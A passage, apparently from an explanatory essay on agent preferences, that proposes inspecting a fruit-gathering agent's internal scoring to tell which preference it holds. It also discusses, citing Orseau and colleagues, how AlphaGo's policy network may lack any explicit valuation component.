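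The better test is to look on day 1 at how the scoring part scores the fruit gathered on day 2. If it already adds 10 points for ten pears on day 2, the gatherer has agent A's preference. If it adds nothing for those pears and 10 points for ten apples, the gatherer has agent B's. We could check that the scores guide the gatherer's choices by changing one score and seeing whether its plan changes. This test would give us evidence about how the gatherer ranks histories it never brings about, even if nobody offers it a lock.

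Many systems may have no such part. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. "It wants to win" describes the network much more briefly than a list of its weights, but the network may have no part that compares winning with losing. If the gatherer worked like this, we might find nothing inside it on day 1 that assigned any value to pears on day 2.
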